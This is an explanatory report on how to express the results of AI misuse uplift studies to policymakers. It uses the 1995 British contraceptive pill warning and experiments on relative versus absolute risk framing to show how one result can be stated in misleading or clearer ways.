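# Reporting AI misuse uplift results to policymakers

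## What an uplift result is and how its size can be stated

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with access to an AI model. Researchers have run such studies on programming, legal work and customer service. Governments are most interested in misuse studies, which test whether a model helps people with a dangerous task such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. Because it would be unethical to have volunteers do the dangerous task itself, they do a safe substitute, and officials then have to judge from the result how much the danger has grown.

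Those judgments feed into law and company policy. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety tests, and developers have tied their own safeguards to risk thresholds. But officials often see only a phrase, and the same experiment can be summarized by saying that the model "doubled" success, added one percentage point, or had "no significant effect".

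### How an uplift study works

In the simplest uplift study, researchers randomly assign each participant to a group that can use the model or a control group that cannot, give both groups the same task, and grade the results the same way. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent and motivation, so if everyone follows the rules, a gap between their results comes from the model or from luck. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with people who had run them, and 15 used this randomized design. The median study had 110 participants and the smallest had fewer than 20.

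*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term "uplift" implies improvement, although the effect of access to a model can also be zero or negative.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that has all the parts. The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 to a group with internet access and the leading language models of the time, and 76 to a control group with internet access only. The team blocked language models on the control group's laptops and network. Participants got a goal for each laboratory task but no instructions. Assessors who did not know who was in which group marked each task as passed or failed against a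 criterion set in advance. People who dropped out counted as failures, which keeps the two groups comparable.

Each of these choices, including who takes part, affects the final number. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, defined a "non-expert" for its biological tasks as someone who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. A result for such people may not carry over to a trained scientist or a state program. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement in their capability could matter more in absolute terms.

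The comparator, meaning whatever the control group has in place of the model, matters at least as much. Most misuse studies give the controls internet access, which was a clear condition until search engines began putting AI-written answers above their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that this can expose the control group to AI help. Participants may also open a chatbot at home after hours. If AI helps at all, this exposure makes the measured effect too small. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had controls use a results tab without AI summaries. That avoids the search problem, but the control group then represents a way of using the internet that is becoming less common.

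Some proposals deliberately fix the comparator at a past date. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests timing people with the latest AI against an estimate of "2022-unaugmented-human work". That comparison measures everything AI has added since 2022, so an official cannot use it to learn what one new release adds to the models already on sale.

A model's measured uplift can be much larger when it is compared with no model than when it is compared with an older one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists published results that include a virology exercise from Anthropic. Participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as controls, compared with 1.82 times for the older Opus 4 and 1.32 times for Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4.5 therefore nearly doubled performance compared with no model. Assuming the control group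 was the same throughout, dividing 1.97 by 1.82 shows that it raised performance by about 8 percent compared with Opus 4. The comparison with no model is relevant to how much society should spend on defenses, while the comparison with Opus 4 is relevant to whether withholding the newest model would achieve much.

Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to include a further condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, nobody can tell whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. Gupta and colleagues distinguished between the model's help with writing a plan from scratch and its help with improving a plan that a participant had already written. To measure improvement, they compared the same people's plans on a first day without the model and a second day with it. No group had a second day without the model, so that comparison cannot separate the model's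 help from the benefit of another day's work.

### Five ways to state one result

The success rate in the control group is the baseline, p₀, and the success rate with the model is p₁. The standard measures of effect are all calculated from these two rates. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) describes these measures for medical reviewers.

| Measure | Formula | Value if the model has no effect |
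|---|---|---|
| Ratio (relative risk) | p₁ / p₀ | 1 |
| Difference (absolute effect) | p₁ − p₀ | 0 |
| Natural frequency | p₀ × N and p₁ × N successes out of the same N attempts | two equal counts |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 1 |
| Number needed | 1 / (p₁ − p₀) | no finite value |

Medicine calls the last of these the number needed to treat, or to harm. In a misuse study, it is the number of people who would have to attempt the task with the model, rather than with only the comparator, to produce one extra success. *Number Needed to Treat (or Harm)* advises reporting it with a description of both conditions, since the figure cannot be interpreted without knowing the alternative.

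Now suppose that a model doubles the success rate, and let the baseline vary.

| Baseline | With the model | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) | Odds ratio | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.0001 | 2.00 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2 | 1 | 2.02 | 100 |
| 40 in 100 | 80 in 100 | 2 | 40 | 6.00 | 2.5 |

The success rate doubles in every row, but that ratio doesn't show how many more people succeed because it omits the baseline. In the top row, a million people would have to try for the model to produce one more success on average. In the bottom row, the model would produce two more successes for every five people who try, and most people who try with its help would succeed.

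The difference shows the absolute size of the change, but it too omits the baseline. A rise from 1 percent to 2 percent and a rise from 50 percent to 51 percent are both one percentage point. With rare disasters, an increase of 0.0001 percentage points looks negligible, but whether it is depends on how many people try and how much damage one success does. An uplift trial measures neither, so forecasters who turn uplift into a yearly risk have to get those numbers from elsewhere. The number needed is the reciprocal of the difference, so it carries the same information.

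Natural frequencies, such as "1 in 100 without the model, 2 in 100 with it", work best here because they give both rates and let a reader work out all the other measures. Both rates have to use the same denominator, because "from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50" is equally correct but harder to read.

In its training slides, Cochrane (2022), the organization behind many medical reviews, rates the difference highest for communication but considers ratios more consistent across populations, because the difference shifts with the baseline risk. Someone who wants to apply a finding from students to a different group may therefore do better to multiply the ratio by that group's own baseline, if it is known. *Clinically useful measures of effect in binary analyses of randomized trials* recommends reporting relative and absolute effects together, and there seems to be little reason not to do the same for uplift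 results.

### When odds pass for chances

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20 percent success rate means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Statistical models often produce odds ratios, which readers tend to mistake for ratios of probabilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. A Transformer news story, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, described this as "almost five times more likely".

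The sentence that reports the odds ratio of 4.7 omits the baseline success rate, which is needed to work out how many times more likely success is with the model. If 1 percent of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds means about 4.5 percent with the model, and "almost five times" is roughly right. With a baseline of 20 percent, the rate with the model is 54 percent, or 2.7 times as high. With a baseline of 40 percent, it is 76 percent, or 1.9 times as high. Taken literally, "five times more likely" would mean a success rate of about 200 percent at that baseline, which is impossible.

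### The ceiling on ratios

Because no success rate can exceed 100 percent, the ratio of the model group's success rate to the control group's rate, p₀, cannot exceed 1 / p₀. If half the controls succeed, the ratio can be at most 2, even if every participant with the model succeeds. The limit is 2.5 with a baseline of 40 percent and 100 with a baseline of 1 percent. A ratio of average scores on a graded scale is also limited, to the top mark divided by the control group's average, but the odds ratio has no upper limit.

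The same ratio can describe very different results. A ratio of 1.8 means 90 percent success if half the controls succeed, but 1.8 percent success if one control in a hundred does. This weakens the case for making the ratio the field's primary measure, which Vaccaro and colleagues propose partly because a number without units allows comparison across tasks and studies. They also suggest 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that should worry a safety team, but no model could reach that ratio on a task that more than a fifth of the controls can do.

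As public tools improve, the uplift ratio can fall even while the difference in success rates grows. Suppose a model raises success on some task from 10 to 40 percent, a ratio of 4 and a difference of 30 points. A few years later, people reach 40 percent with free tools alone and 90 percent with the newest model. The ratio has fallen to 2.25, but the difference has grown to 50 points, and far more people can do the task.

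At the other extreme, when no one in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the true baseline is zero, but it is risky in a small study, where a control group can have no successes by chance. If people without the model really succeed a quarter of the time, a control group of ten will contain no successes in about 6 percent of studies.

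### Intervals and significance

A trial with other participants would have given a somewhat different number, so every estimate needs a margin of error. This is usually a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. The British protocol study found an odds ratio of 4.7, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with prior assumptions, use a credible interval for the same purpose. A result is usually called statistically significant if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time when the model has no effect. This generally means that the 95 percent interval excludes 1 for a ratio, or 0 for a difference.

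A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the model has no effect. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of the 76 controls. The ratio of the completion rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Nor does a significant result show that an effect is large, since a large enough study can make a trivial effect significant.

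Researchers disagree about how strict the test should be. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and they want any claim of safety to rest on evidence that the effect lies within preset bounds. To limit false positives in a young field, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.5 percent instead of the conventional 5 percent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies and prefers a rich description of how people use the system, on the ground that regulators do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. This conflicts with developers'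 own thresholds, which do require such an answer.

An interval is useful under any of these views because officials can apply their own tolerance for error to it, which they cannot do with a verdict alone. The *Principles and Guidelines* build on this with a test for claims, under which a sound claim should fit into a sentence that names the population, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the outcome, the comparator and the study period.

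### A chain of steps

Most serious harms require several steps in a row, and a trial usually covers only some of them. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and success at one step does not affect the chances at the next. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3.1 percent. If a model raises the chance of success at each step to 60 percent, the chance of completing all five becomes 0.6 to the fifth power, or 7.8 percent. The overall chance rises by a factor of about 2.5, even though the chance at each step rises by a factor of only 1.2, which might go undetected in a small trial.

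The difference is 4.7 percentage points. If each step's probability had risen from 10 to 12 percent instead, the overall ratio would still be about 2.5, but the overall probability would have risen from 1 in 100,000 to about 2.5 in 100,000.

If one step stays at zero, for example because the person cannot obtain a material and the model cannot supply it, the total stays at zero however much the other four steps improve. A trial of those four alone would still accurately report that the chance of finishing them had risen from 6.3 to 13 percent, a ratio of about 2.1. The reverse case is more worrying. If the model raises the blocked step from zero to 10 percent and changes nothing else, the total rises from zero to 0.6 percent, so a task that was impossible becomes possible.

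Multiplying the success rates assumes that the steps are independent, which may not be true in practice. If the same skilled half of the participants pass every step, total success is 50 percent, and a rise to 60 percent gives a ratio of only 1.2. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models biological risk as a series of steps that an actor must pass, with more powerful actors having a better chance at each one. In that model, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, although weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, however, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. An AI model that removes a step could therefore change who poses the threat as well as how large it is.

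### Four things "success" can mean

Success in an uplift result may be a test score, a graded plan, a completed laboratory task or actual harm. Officials ultimately care only about actual harm, but no trial measures it, so the other three serve as proxy outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on questions and computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts who did not know which group had written a plan rated its accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of working. Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, which produced the ratio of 2.53, also scored written plans. Hong and colleagues counted completed laboratory tasks.

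Doubling one of these measures does not necessarily double another. Scores are especially easy to misread because points on a scale need not correspond to any probability. The UK AI Security Institute grades protocols on a ten-point scale, and any protocol scoring below five lacks an essential component and cannot work. If a model raised each of a group's protocols from two points to four, their scores would double, but none of the protocols would work. The institute's figure of 4.7 avoids this problem because it concerns the odds of a feasible protocol. An expert's estimate that a plan has a 20 percent chance of working looks more like a probability, but it is still the expert's opinion of a written plan.

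There is also a large gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out in a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the 4.7 result substantiated "protocol writing, not production", and discusses it alongside the laboratory trial in which language models had no significant effect on completion. Someone with a good document still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make the product. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work should not be compared directly.

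Uplift can also be measured as a gain in speed, but this measure can mislead. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that novices who completed a hacking challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, a result that was not statistically significant. The figure covers only those who finished, and AI may change who finishes. If AI helps slower people finish, including them lowers the AI group's average speed.

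### What counts as distortion

Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2022) report in *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* that both laypeople and health professionals find a treatment's effect larger and more convincing when it is stated in relative rather than absolute terms. In their example, one treatment cuts a risk from 10 to 5 percent and another cuts it from 2 to 1 percent. Both reduce the risk by 50 percent in relative terms, but the absolute reductions are 5 percentage points and 1 percentage point.

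Distortion, in this sense, occurs when a reader's estimate or decision changes although the evidence, meaning the trial's data, has not. For example, two officials might reach different decisions about the same trial because one read a summary with the word "doubled" and the other read a summary with "from 1 to 2 in a million". This would happen partly because the first summary left out the baseline. It is not distortion when an official changes their mind because a new trial found something different, or because someone measured a baseline that had been a guess.

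The definition is not enough to determine which of the two officials is wrong. Relative figures can make a negligible risk look urgent, while absolute figures can make a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe look like nothing. An official who dismisses that increase because the absolute figure is small may be making the more serious mistake.

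## The 1995 contraceptive pill warning: a doubled risk of blood clots

In October 1995 the British government warned that some contraceptive pills carried twice the blood clot risk of others. About 1.5 million women were taking the brands concerned. The original risk was so low that doubling it meant about 15 more clots a year for every 100,000 users. But many women stopped taking the pill, and conceptions and abortions rose.

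### What the committee announced

The warning concerned combined pills, which contain two hormones, an estrogen and a progestogen. The newer "third-generation" brands used desogestrel or gestodene as the progestogen, while the most common older brands used levonorgestrel. All combined pills raise the risk of venous thromboembolism, in which a clot forms in a vein and can travel to the lungs. Between 1 and 2 percent of cases are fatal, according to *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001), a report by the European medicines regulator, EMEA.

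The first sign of a difference between brands came from early results of a World Health Organization study, which reached the Medicines Control Agency, then the British regulator, in July 1995. The agency wanted confirmation, the Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament (Hansard, 1995). It asked Professor Spitzer to speed up the analysis of an international study and arranged for Professor Jick to examine the records of British family doctors. Both had results by early October. The Committee on Safety of Medicines, an independent panel that advised the government, received its papers on the morning of October 12 and met at 10 a.m. the next day (Hansard, 1995).

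All three studies compared women whose doctors had already chosen a pill for them, rather than assigning pills at random. If doctors tended to give the newer brands to women at higher risk, those brands would look worse than they were. The studies were also unpublished. Still, *Advising women on which pill to take* (Guillebaud, 1995) pointed out that they covered different populations, used two different methods and reached similar results, most of them statistically significant.

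The committee's chairman wrote to doctors and pharmacists on October 18. In *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, the Chief Medical Officer, Calman (1995), told newspaper readers the central finding, that the newer pills were "associated with twice the risk of venous thrombosis". In a press release, the chairman said women taking them should generally change brands unless they could not tolerate the alternatives. Officials also told women to keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor, and stressed that pregnancy carried a higher risk of clots than any of the pills. Farmer, Williams and colleagues (2000) later noted in *Effect of 1995 pill scare on rates of venous thromboembolism among women* that the committee gave no confidence interval for the doubling.

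### How the news reached doctors

The agency planned to warn doctors only a few hours before the public. It began posting 190,000 first-class letters at 4:30 p.m. on Wednesday, October 18. It also faxed hospital pharmacists and sent an electronic message overnight to local directors of public health, who were supposed to pass it on to family doctors. The public announcement was due on Thursday afternoon.

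Broadcasters began calling the Department of Health at about 9 a.m. on Thursday. Calman believed that a recipient of the letter had told them. The agency moved the announcement forward to noon so that the lunchtime news would carry an official version. Harriet Harman, the opposition's health spokeswoman, told Parliament that some doctors had still received nothing by the end of Friday and had to advise patients from television and newspaper reports. She also said that callers could not get through to the government helpline all day Friday.

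### The rates behind "twice the risk"

The government had estimates of the actual rates by October 13, as a minister confirmed the following June in a written answer in Hansard (1996). The table compares the British figures with those EMEA published six years later. Jeremy Bray, a Labour member of Parliament, gave the British figure for women not taking the pill in a debate recorded in Hansard (1996). The British figure for pregnancy is based on Dorrell's remark that the risk in pregnancy was almost exactly twice that of the newer pills.

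| Group | Clots per 100,000 women a year, British figures of 1995–96 | Clots per 100,000 women a year, EMEA 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the pill | 5 | 5 to 10 |
| Older pills | 15 | 20 |
| Newer pills | 30 | 30 to 40 |
| Pregnancy | about 60 | 60 per 100,000 pregnancies |

EMEA's figure for pregnancy is 60 clots per 100,000 pregnancies, while its other figures are per 100,000 women a year. If all 60 clots occur within nine months, the rate for pregnancy is about 80 per 100,000 women a year, so the usual comparison slightly understates the risk of pregnancy.

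In the British figures, the yearly risk of a clot is twice as high on the newer pills as on the older ones, and the absolute difference is 0.015 percentage points. That is one extra clot a year for about every 6,700 women who take a newer pill instead of an older one. Since 1 to 2 percent of clots are fatal, there would be one extra death a year for roughly every 330,000 to 670,000 women.

According to Hansard, the government estimated that following the committee's advice would prevent about two deaths and 100 to 150 clots a year nationwide. Multiplying the difference in risk by 1.5 million users gives 225 clots, and the minister did not explain why the government's estimate was lower. Either number is small for a national health problem, but most women could avoid the extra risk by changing brands.

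### Pregnancies and abortions

Women and doctors quickly moved away from the newer pills. In the 304 medical practices that Farmer and colleagues examined, the newer brands' share of combined pill use fell from 53 percent before the warning to 14 percent after it. The committee wanted women to switch to older brands, but overall use of combined pills also fell, by 14 percent among women aged 15 to 19 and by 12 percent among those aged 20 to 24.

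Abortions in England and Wales had been declining, but then rose. *Figures confirm Pill scare abortion rise* (Brown, 1997) reported 42,990 abortions in the first quarter of 1996, 2,688 more than in the same quarter of 1995. The Independent's *Pill scare is blamed for rise in abortions* reported a rise of 5,241 in the second quarter. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier matters because the abortion rate is normally highest from January to March. Comparing early 1996 with the last months of 1995 would attribute part of that seasonal peak to the warning.

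Laurance (1997), in *Abortions leapt after Pill scare*, reported that a study published by the Office for National Statistics that year estimated there were 30,000 more conceptions and 10,000 more abortions than expected. Any such count depends on what would have happened without the warning. According to Hansard, the Department of Health said in April 1996 that nobody could estimate the effect on pregnancies and abortions.

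The economists Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) later made a good attempt to estimate the warning's effect in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*. They measured how conceptions changed between the months before and after October 1995, and subtracted the change across the same months a year earlier to remove the ordinary seasonal pattern. They estimated that over the following five months the warning raised conceptions by 7.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4.2 to 10.7), abortions by 9.5 percent (4.2 to 15.1) and births by 6.9 percent (3.9 to 10.0). The same calculation for years without a warning showed no change in 1996 or 1997, and only a small, unstable rise in conceptions in 1993.

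The age pattern also fits. Conceptions rose by 8 to 11 percent among women under 30, who had been more likely to cut back on the pill, but by less than 3 percent among women over 35. The size of the increase is plausible too. 9.5 percent of the abortions in the first half of 1995 is about 7,400, which is close to the increase of 7,929 in the first half of 1996.

The warning therefore probably caused most of the rise. That finding covers the whole episode, including the leak, the headlines and the confusion in doctors' offices. Del Bono and colleagues had no group of women who heard the same news in different words, so they could not estimate how many pregnancies resulted from the phrase "twice the risk".

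The main harm of the episode was unwanted pregnancy. Pregnancy itself causes clots, but the extra pregnancies probably did not cause more clots than the warning prevented. At EMEA's rate, 30,000 extra pregnancies would cause about 18 clots, far fewer than the 100 to 150 a year that the government expected to prevent.

### Whether the risk had really doubled

All of this assumes that the newer pills were more dangerous, which researchers disputed for years. In 2000 two teams analyzed the same British database of family doctors' records and reached opposite conclusions.

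Farmer and colleagues reasoned that if the newer pills doubled the risk, clots among pill users should have become rarer once most women had switched. They found no such fall. The age-adjusted clot rate after the warning was 1.04 times the earlier rate (interval 0.78 to 1.39). They calculated that a true doubling would have led to about 69 clots in the later period, but doctors recorded 97. Their department received grants from three makers of the newer pills, though they said the companies had no control over the research.

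Jick's team compared the two kinds of pill directly. Users of the newer pills had 37 to 41 clots per 100,000 women a year, compared with 20 to 23 for users of levonorgestrel pills, according to a digest of the study by the Guttmacher Institute, an American research organization. After adjusting for age, the team found a rate 1.9 times as high among users of the newer pills. In a second analysis, the team matched each woman who had a clot with other pill users of the same age at the same practice, and adjusted for weight, smoking and length of use. This gave an odds ratio of 2.3, which is very close to the ratio of risks because clots are so rare.

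The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the newer pills doubled the risk and their share of use fell from 53 to 14 percent, the average risk among all pill users would fall to about 0.74 times its earlier level, ignoring age. That is just outside Farmer's interval. If the newer pills multiplied the risk by 1.7 instead, the average would fall to 0.80 times its earlier level, which is inside the interval. The comparison of 97 clots with 69 looks stronger, but its published margin of error appears to leave out the uncertainty in the 69, which is itself an estimate.

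A before-and-after comparison can also be distorted by anything else that changed in those years, such as how often doctors diagnosed clots or which women took the pill. Farmer and colleagues considered better diagnosis, but argued that it would have caused a sudden jump in cases, which they did not see. Jick's team also made a before-and-after comparison, and found 35 clots after the switch, against 44 expected without it. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the direct comparison of the pills is better evidence.

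According to Farmer and colleagues, the British regulator lowered its estimate from 2 to 1.7 in 1999 without giving its reasons in the statement. Two years later EMEA reviewed the research, whose estimates ranged from 0.8 to 4.2, and settled on a range of 1.5 to 2.0. It also cited laboratory evidence that the newer pills had a stronger effect on clotting factors in the blood. Del Bono and colleagues write that Farmer's study disproved the original results, but EMEA reached the opposite conclusion in its later review. In *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), the British government still listed levonorgestrel pills among those with the lowest risk. The committee's ratio may have been somewhat too high, but the newer pills did carry a higher risk.

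### The case for warning early

The committee had advised that there was an "urgent need" to inform doctors and the public before the studies appeared in journals. Dorrell argued that the government had a duty to pass on safety information as soon as it could, and that it would have faced accusations of a cover-up if it had waited and the news had come out. He also thought that 190,000 health professionals were unlikely to keep a secret, and the leak on Thursday morning tends to support this view.

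Stewart-Brown and Pyper (1996), in *CSM should rethink its approach for such announcements*, cite Klim McPherson's calculation that issuing the warning before publication saved one life and prevented 80 clots. That estimate seems high, since 80 clots is more than half of what the government expected to prevent in a full year. Stewart-Brown and Pyper criticized the announcement, but they did not object to its coming before publication.

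Others did object to the haste. In *Was Committee on Safety of Medicines' advice arrived at lawfully?*, Watt (1995) argued that the committee had not considered all the relevant data. Scotland's chief medical officer called the decision to publicize the warning "an error of judgment" and said the health departments owed family doctors an apology. Simon Hughes, the Liberal Democrats' health spokesman, asked why a matter regulators had known about for months suddenly required a committee meeting at two days' notice.

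The agency could have taken a few days to prepare doctors without waiting for the journals to publish. The government estimated that each week of delay would have led to two or three more clots nationwide. The agency had already spent three months gathering evidence, so another week to get advice to doctors would have added little harm, provided that the news did not leak.

### Wording, timing and advice

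The wording would have been a problem even with better preparation, because neither Dorrell's statement to Parliament nor Calman's newspaper article gave the number of clots among users of either kind of pill. Both men helpfully compared the pills with pregnancy, but a woman who heard "twice the risk" and "half the risk of pregnancy" still could not tell whether her chance of a clot was 3 in 10 or 3 in 10,000. Hughes cited a survey of 1,300 users of the newer pills in which half had lost some confidence in them, and teenagers were particularly confused about the size of the risk.

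Ann Furedi of the charity Birth Control Trust argued in The Independent's *A bitter pill to swallow* that the government could have presented the same research as good news. Doctors had usually quoted a risk of 30 clots per 100,000 women for the pill in general. The studies put the newer pills at about that level and the older ones at half of it, so no pill was more dangerous than people had believed. When Hughes made a similar argument, Bray replied that the studies had still found a difference between the two kinds of pill.

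A woman deciding whether to stop taking the pill needed to know that her risk was no higher than doctors had thought, and lower than in pregnancy. Someone choosing between brands needed to know that one carried twice the risk of the other. A purely reassuring announcement would have hidden this difference. Giving the clot rates for both pills and for pregnancy would have given both women the information they needed. Nobody tested such an announcement in 1995, although later experiments have compared statements of relative and absolute risk.

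The late letters caused separate harm, because the government had told more than a million women to consult doctors who often knew no more than they did. But earlier letters would have done little for women who stopped taking the pill before any doctor could have advised them. According to a survey that Hughes cited, 12 percent of users at one Oxfordshire practice stopped on the day of the warning.

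The government also told women to keep taking the pill, and by Bray's account the general news media passed that message on accurately. But doctors lacked practical guidance on moving patients from one brand to another. Hughes told Parliament that some doctors had instructed women to stop at once, even mid-cycle, while others had switched them immediately. A second letter went out on October 26, eight days after the first, with advice on managing patients, prepared with the Family Planning Association. The regulator spent more than £90,000 on it. Ministers maintained that it supplemented the first letter, but Hughes called it a correction.

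On April 7, 1999, the government announced the results of a further review of these pills and sent doctors an electronic message, along with an information sheet they could give their patients, according to Hansard (1999).

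## Experiments comparing relative and absolute risk with patients, doctors and news readers

In the summer of 1997, less than two years after the British pill warning, interviewers telephoned 952 adults in Michigan and asked them to advise a friend about a drug. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004) report the answers in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*. Most experiments on risk formats ask about the benefits of a treatment. This one also asked about an added harm, which is what the pill warning and misuse studies report, and it described the same harm to different people in different words.

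### A drug that doubles the risk of breast cancer

The interviewers said that the friend was very likely to get a crippling bone disease, and that the drug would greatly reduce that risk. Two thirds of respondents (66.8 percent) said she should take it. The interviewers then told one randomly chosen group that the drug would also double her risk of breast cancer, and 21.2 percent of this group recommended it. They told another randomly chosen group that her chance of getting breast cancer was 1 in 10,000 without the drug and would be 2 in 10,000 with it, and 49.0 percent recommended it.

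Both groups heard about a doubling, but only the second heard how rare the cancer was. Hembroff and colleagues think that people in the first group assumed a baseline that was too high, because people tend to exaggerate the risk of cancer. A high guess was understandable, though, since a woman's real lifetime risk of breast cancer is far higher than 1 in 10,000 and the interviewers did not say what period their figure covered. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, recommends stating the time period and group of people that a number applies to.

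The remaining respondents heard about an extra benefit, a lower risk of heart disease, and the wording made almost no difference. When told the drug cut the risk "by more than half", 73.3 percent recommended it, compared with 71.6 percent when told it cut the risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. Hembroff and colleagues suggest that the stated risk of heart disease was close to what people already assumed. If so, a ratio misleads people mainly when they misjudge the baseline.

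Finally, the interviewers told each participant the fact they had not yet heard, again in one of the two formats. The table shows the percentage who recommended the drug once they knew about both diseases.

| | Heart disease risk falls by more than half | Heart disease risk falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer risk doubles | 22.3 | 31.3 |
| Breast cancer risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 62.8 | 42.9 |

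Among 10,000 such women, the drug would cause one extra case of breast cancer and prevent 30 cases of heart disease. Yet of the people who heard both risks in absolute terms, as many advised against the drug as recommended it. They also viewed the drug less favorably than people who heard only that the risk of heart disease would fall by more than half. This result does not fit well with Hembroff and colleagues' conclusion that people decide quite rationally when they have absolute figures. One possible reason is that the figures had three different denominators, and a listener on the telephone could easily mistake the change from "1 in 200" to "1 in 500" for an increase.

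### More persuasive, but no better understood

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Cochrane, 2011) pools the experiments done by late 2007, covering 35 studies with 83 comparisons between formats.

The studies used different rating scales, so the reviewers converted the results to standardized differences. A standardized difference is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, a standardized difference of 0.5 is a gap of one point. In the table, a positive number means the first format scored higher, and the brackets show the 95 percent confidence interval.

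| Formats compared | How well people understood it | How large the effect seemed | How persuasive it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction and absolute difference | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction and number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute difference and number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

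If scores follow a bell curve, a standardized difference of 0.66 means the average person who saw a relative reduction was more persuaded than about 75 percent of those who saw the absolute difference. The same calculation for 0.41 gives about 66 percent. Average understanding was almost identical for the two formats, although the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate advantage for either.

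People understood the number needed to treat less well than either relative or absolute risk reduction, perhaps because a smaller number means a more effective treatment. The equivalent figure in a misuse study, the number of people who would need AI access for one more to succeed, would probably confuse readers in the same way.

Cochrane also found that people understand natural frequencies better than percentages, with a standardized difference of 0.69. But that result comes from studies of diagnostic and screening tests, where people have to work out how likely a disease is after a positive result. It does not show that "2 in 100" is clearer than "2 percent" in a report on a treatment or an AI model.

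None of the 83 comparisons measured what people went on to do. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality, partly because of this and partly because results varied between studies.

### Doctors react much as patients do

Cochrane found no overall difference in these effects between health professionals and consumers. In a later trial in Geneva, both groups answered the same questions. According to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), researchers mailed surveys to every doctor in the city and to 1,121 recent hospital patients, and more than half of each group replied. The surveys described an imaginary trial in which 96 percent of patients survived with a new drug and 94 percent with an old one. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of the result.

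*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94 percent of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68 percent when they saw the absolute reduction. (This is a different team from the Farmer group that studied the pill warning.) Among patients, the figures were 90 and 67 percent. When doctors saw the absolute increase in survival, 52 percent agreed.

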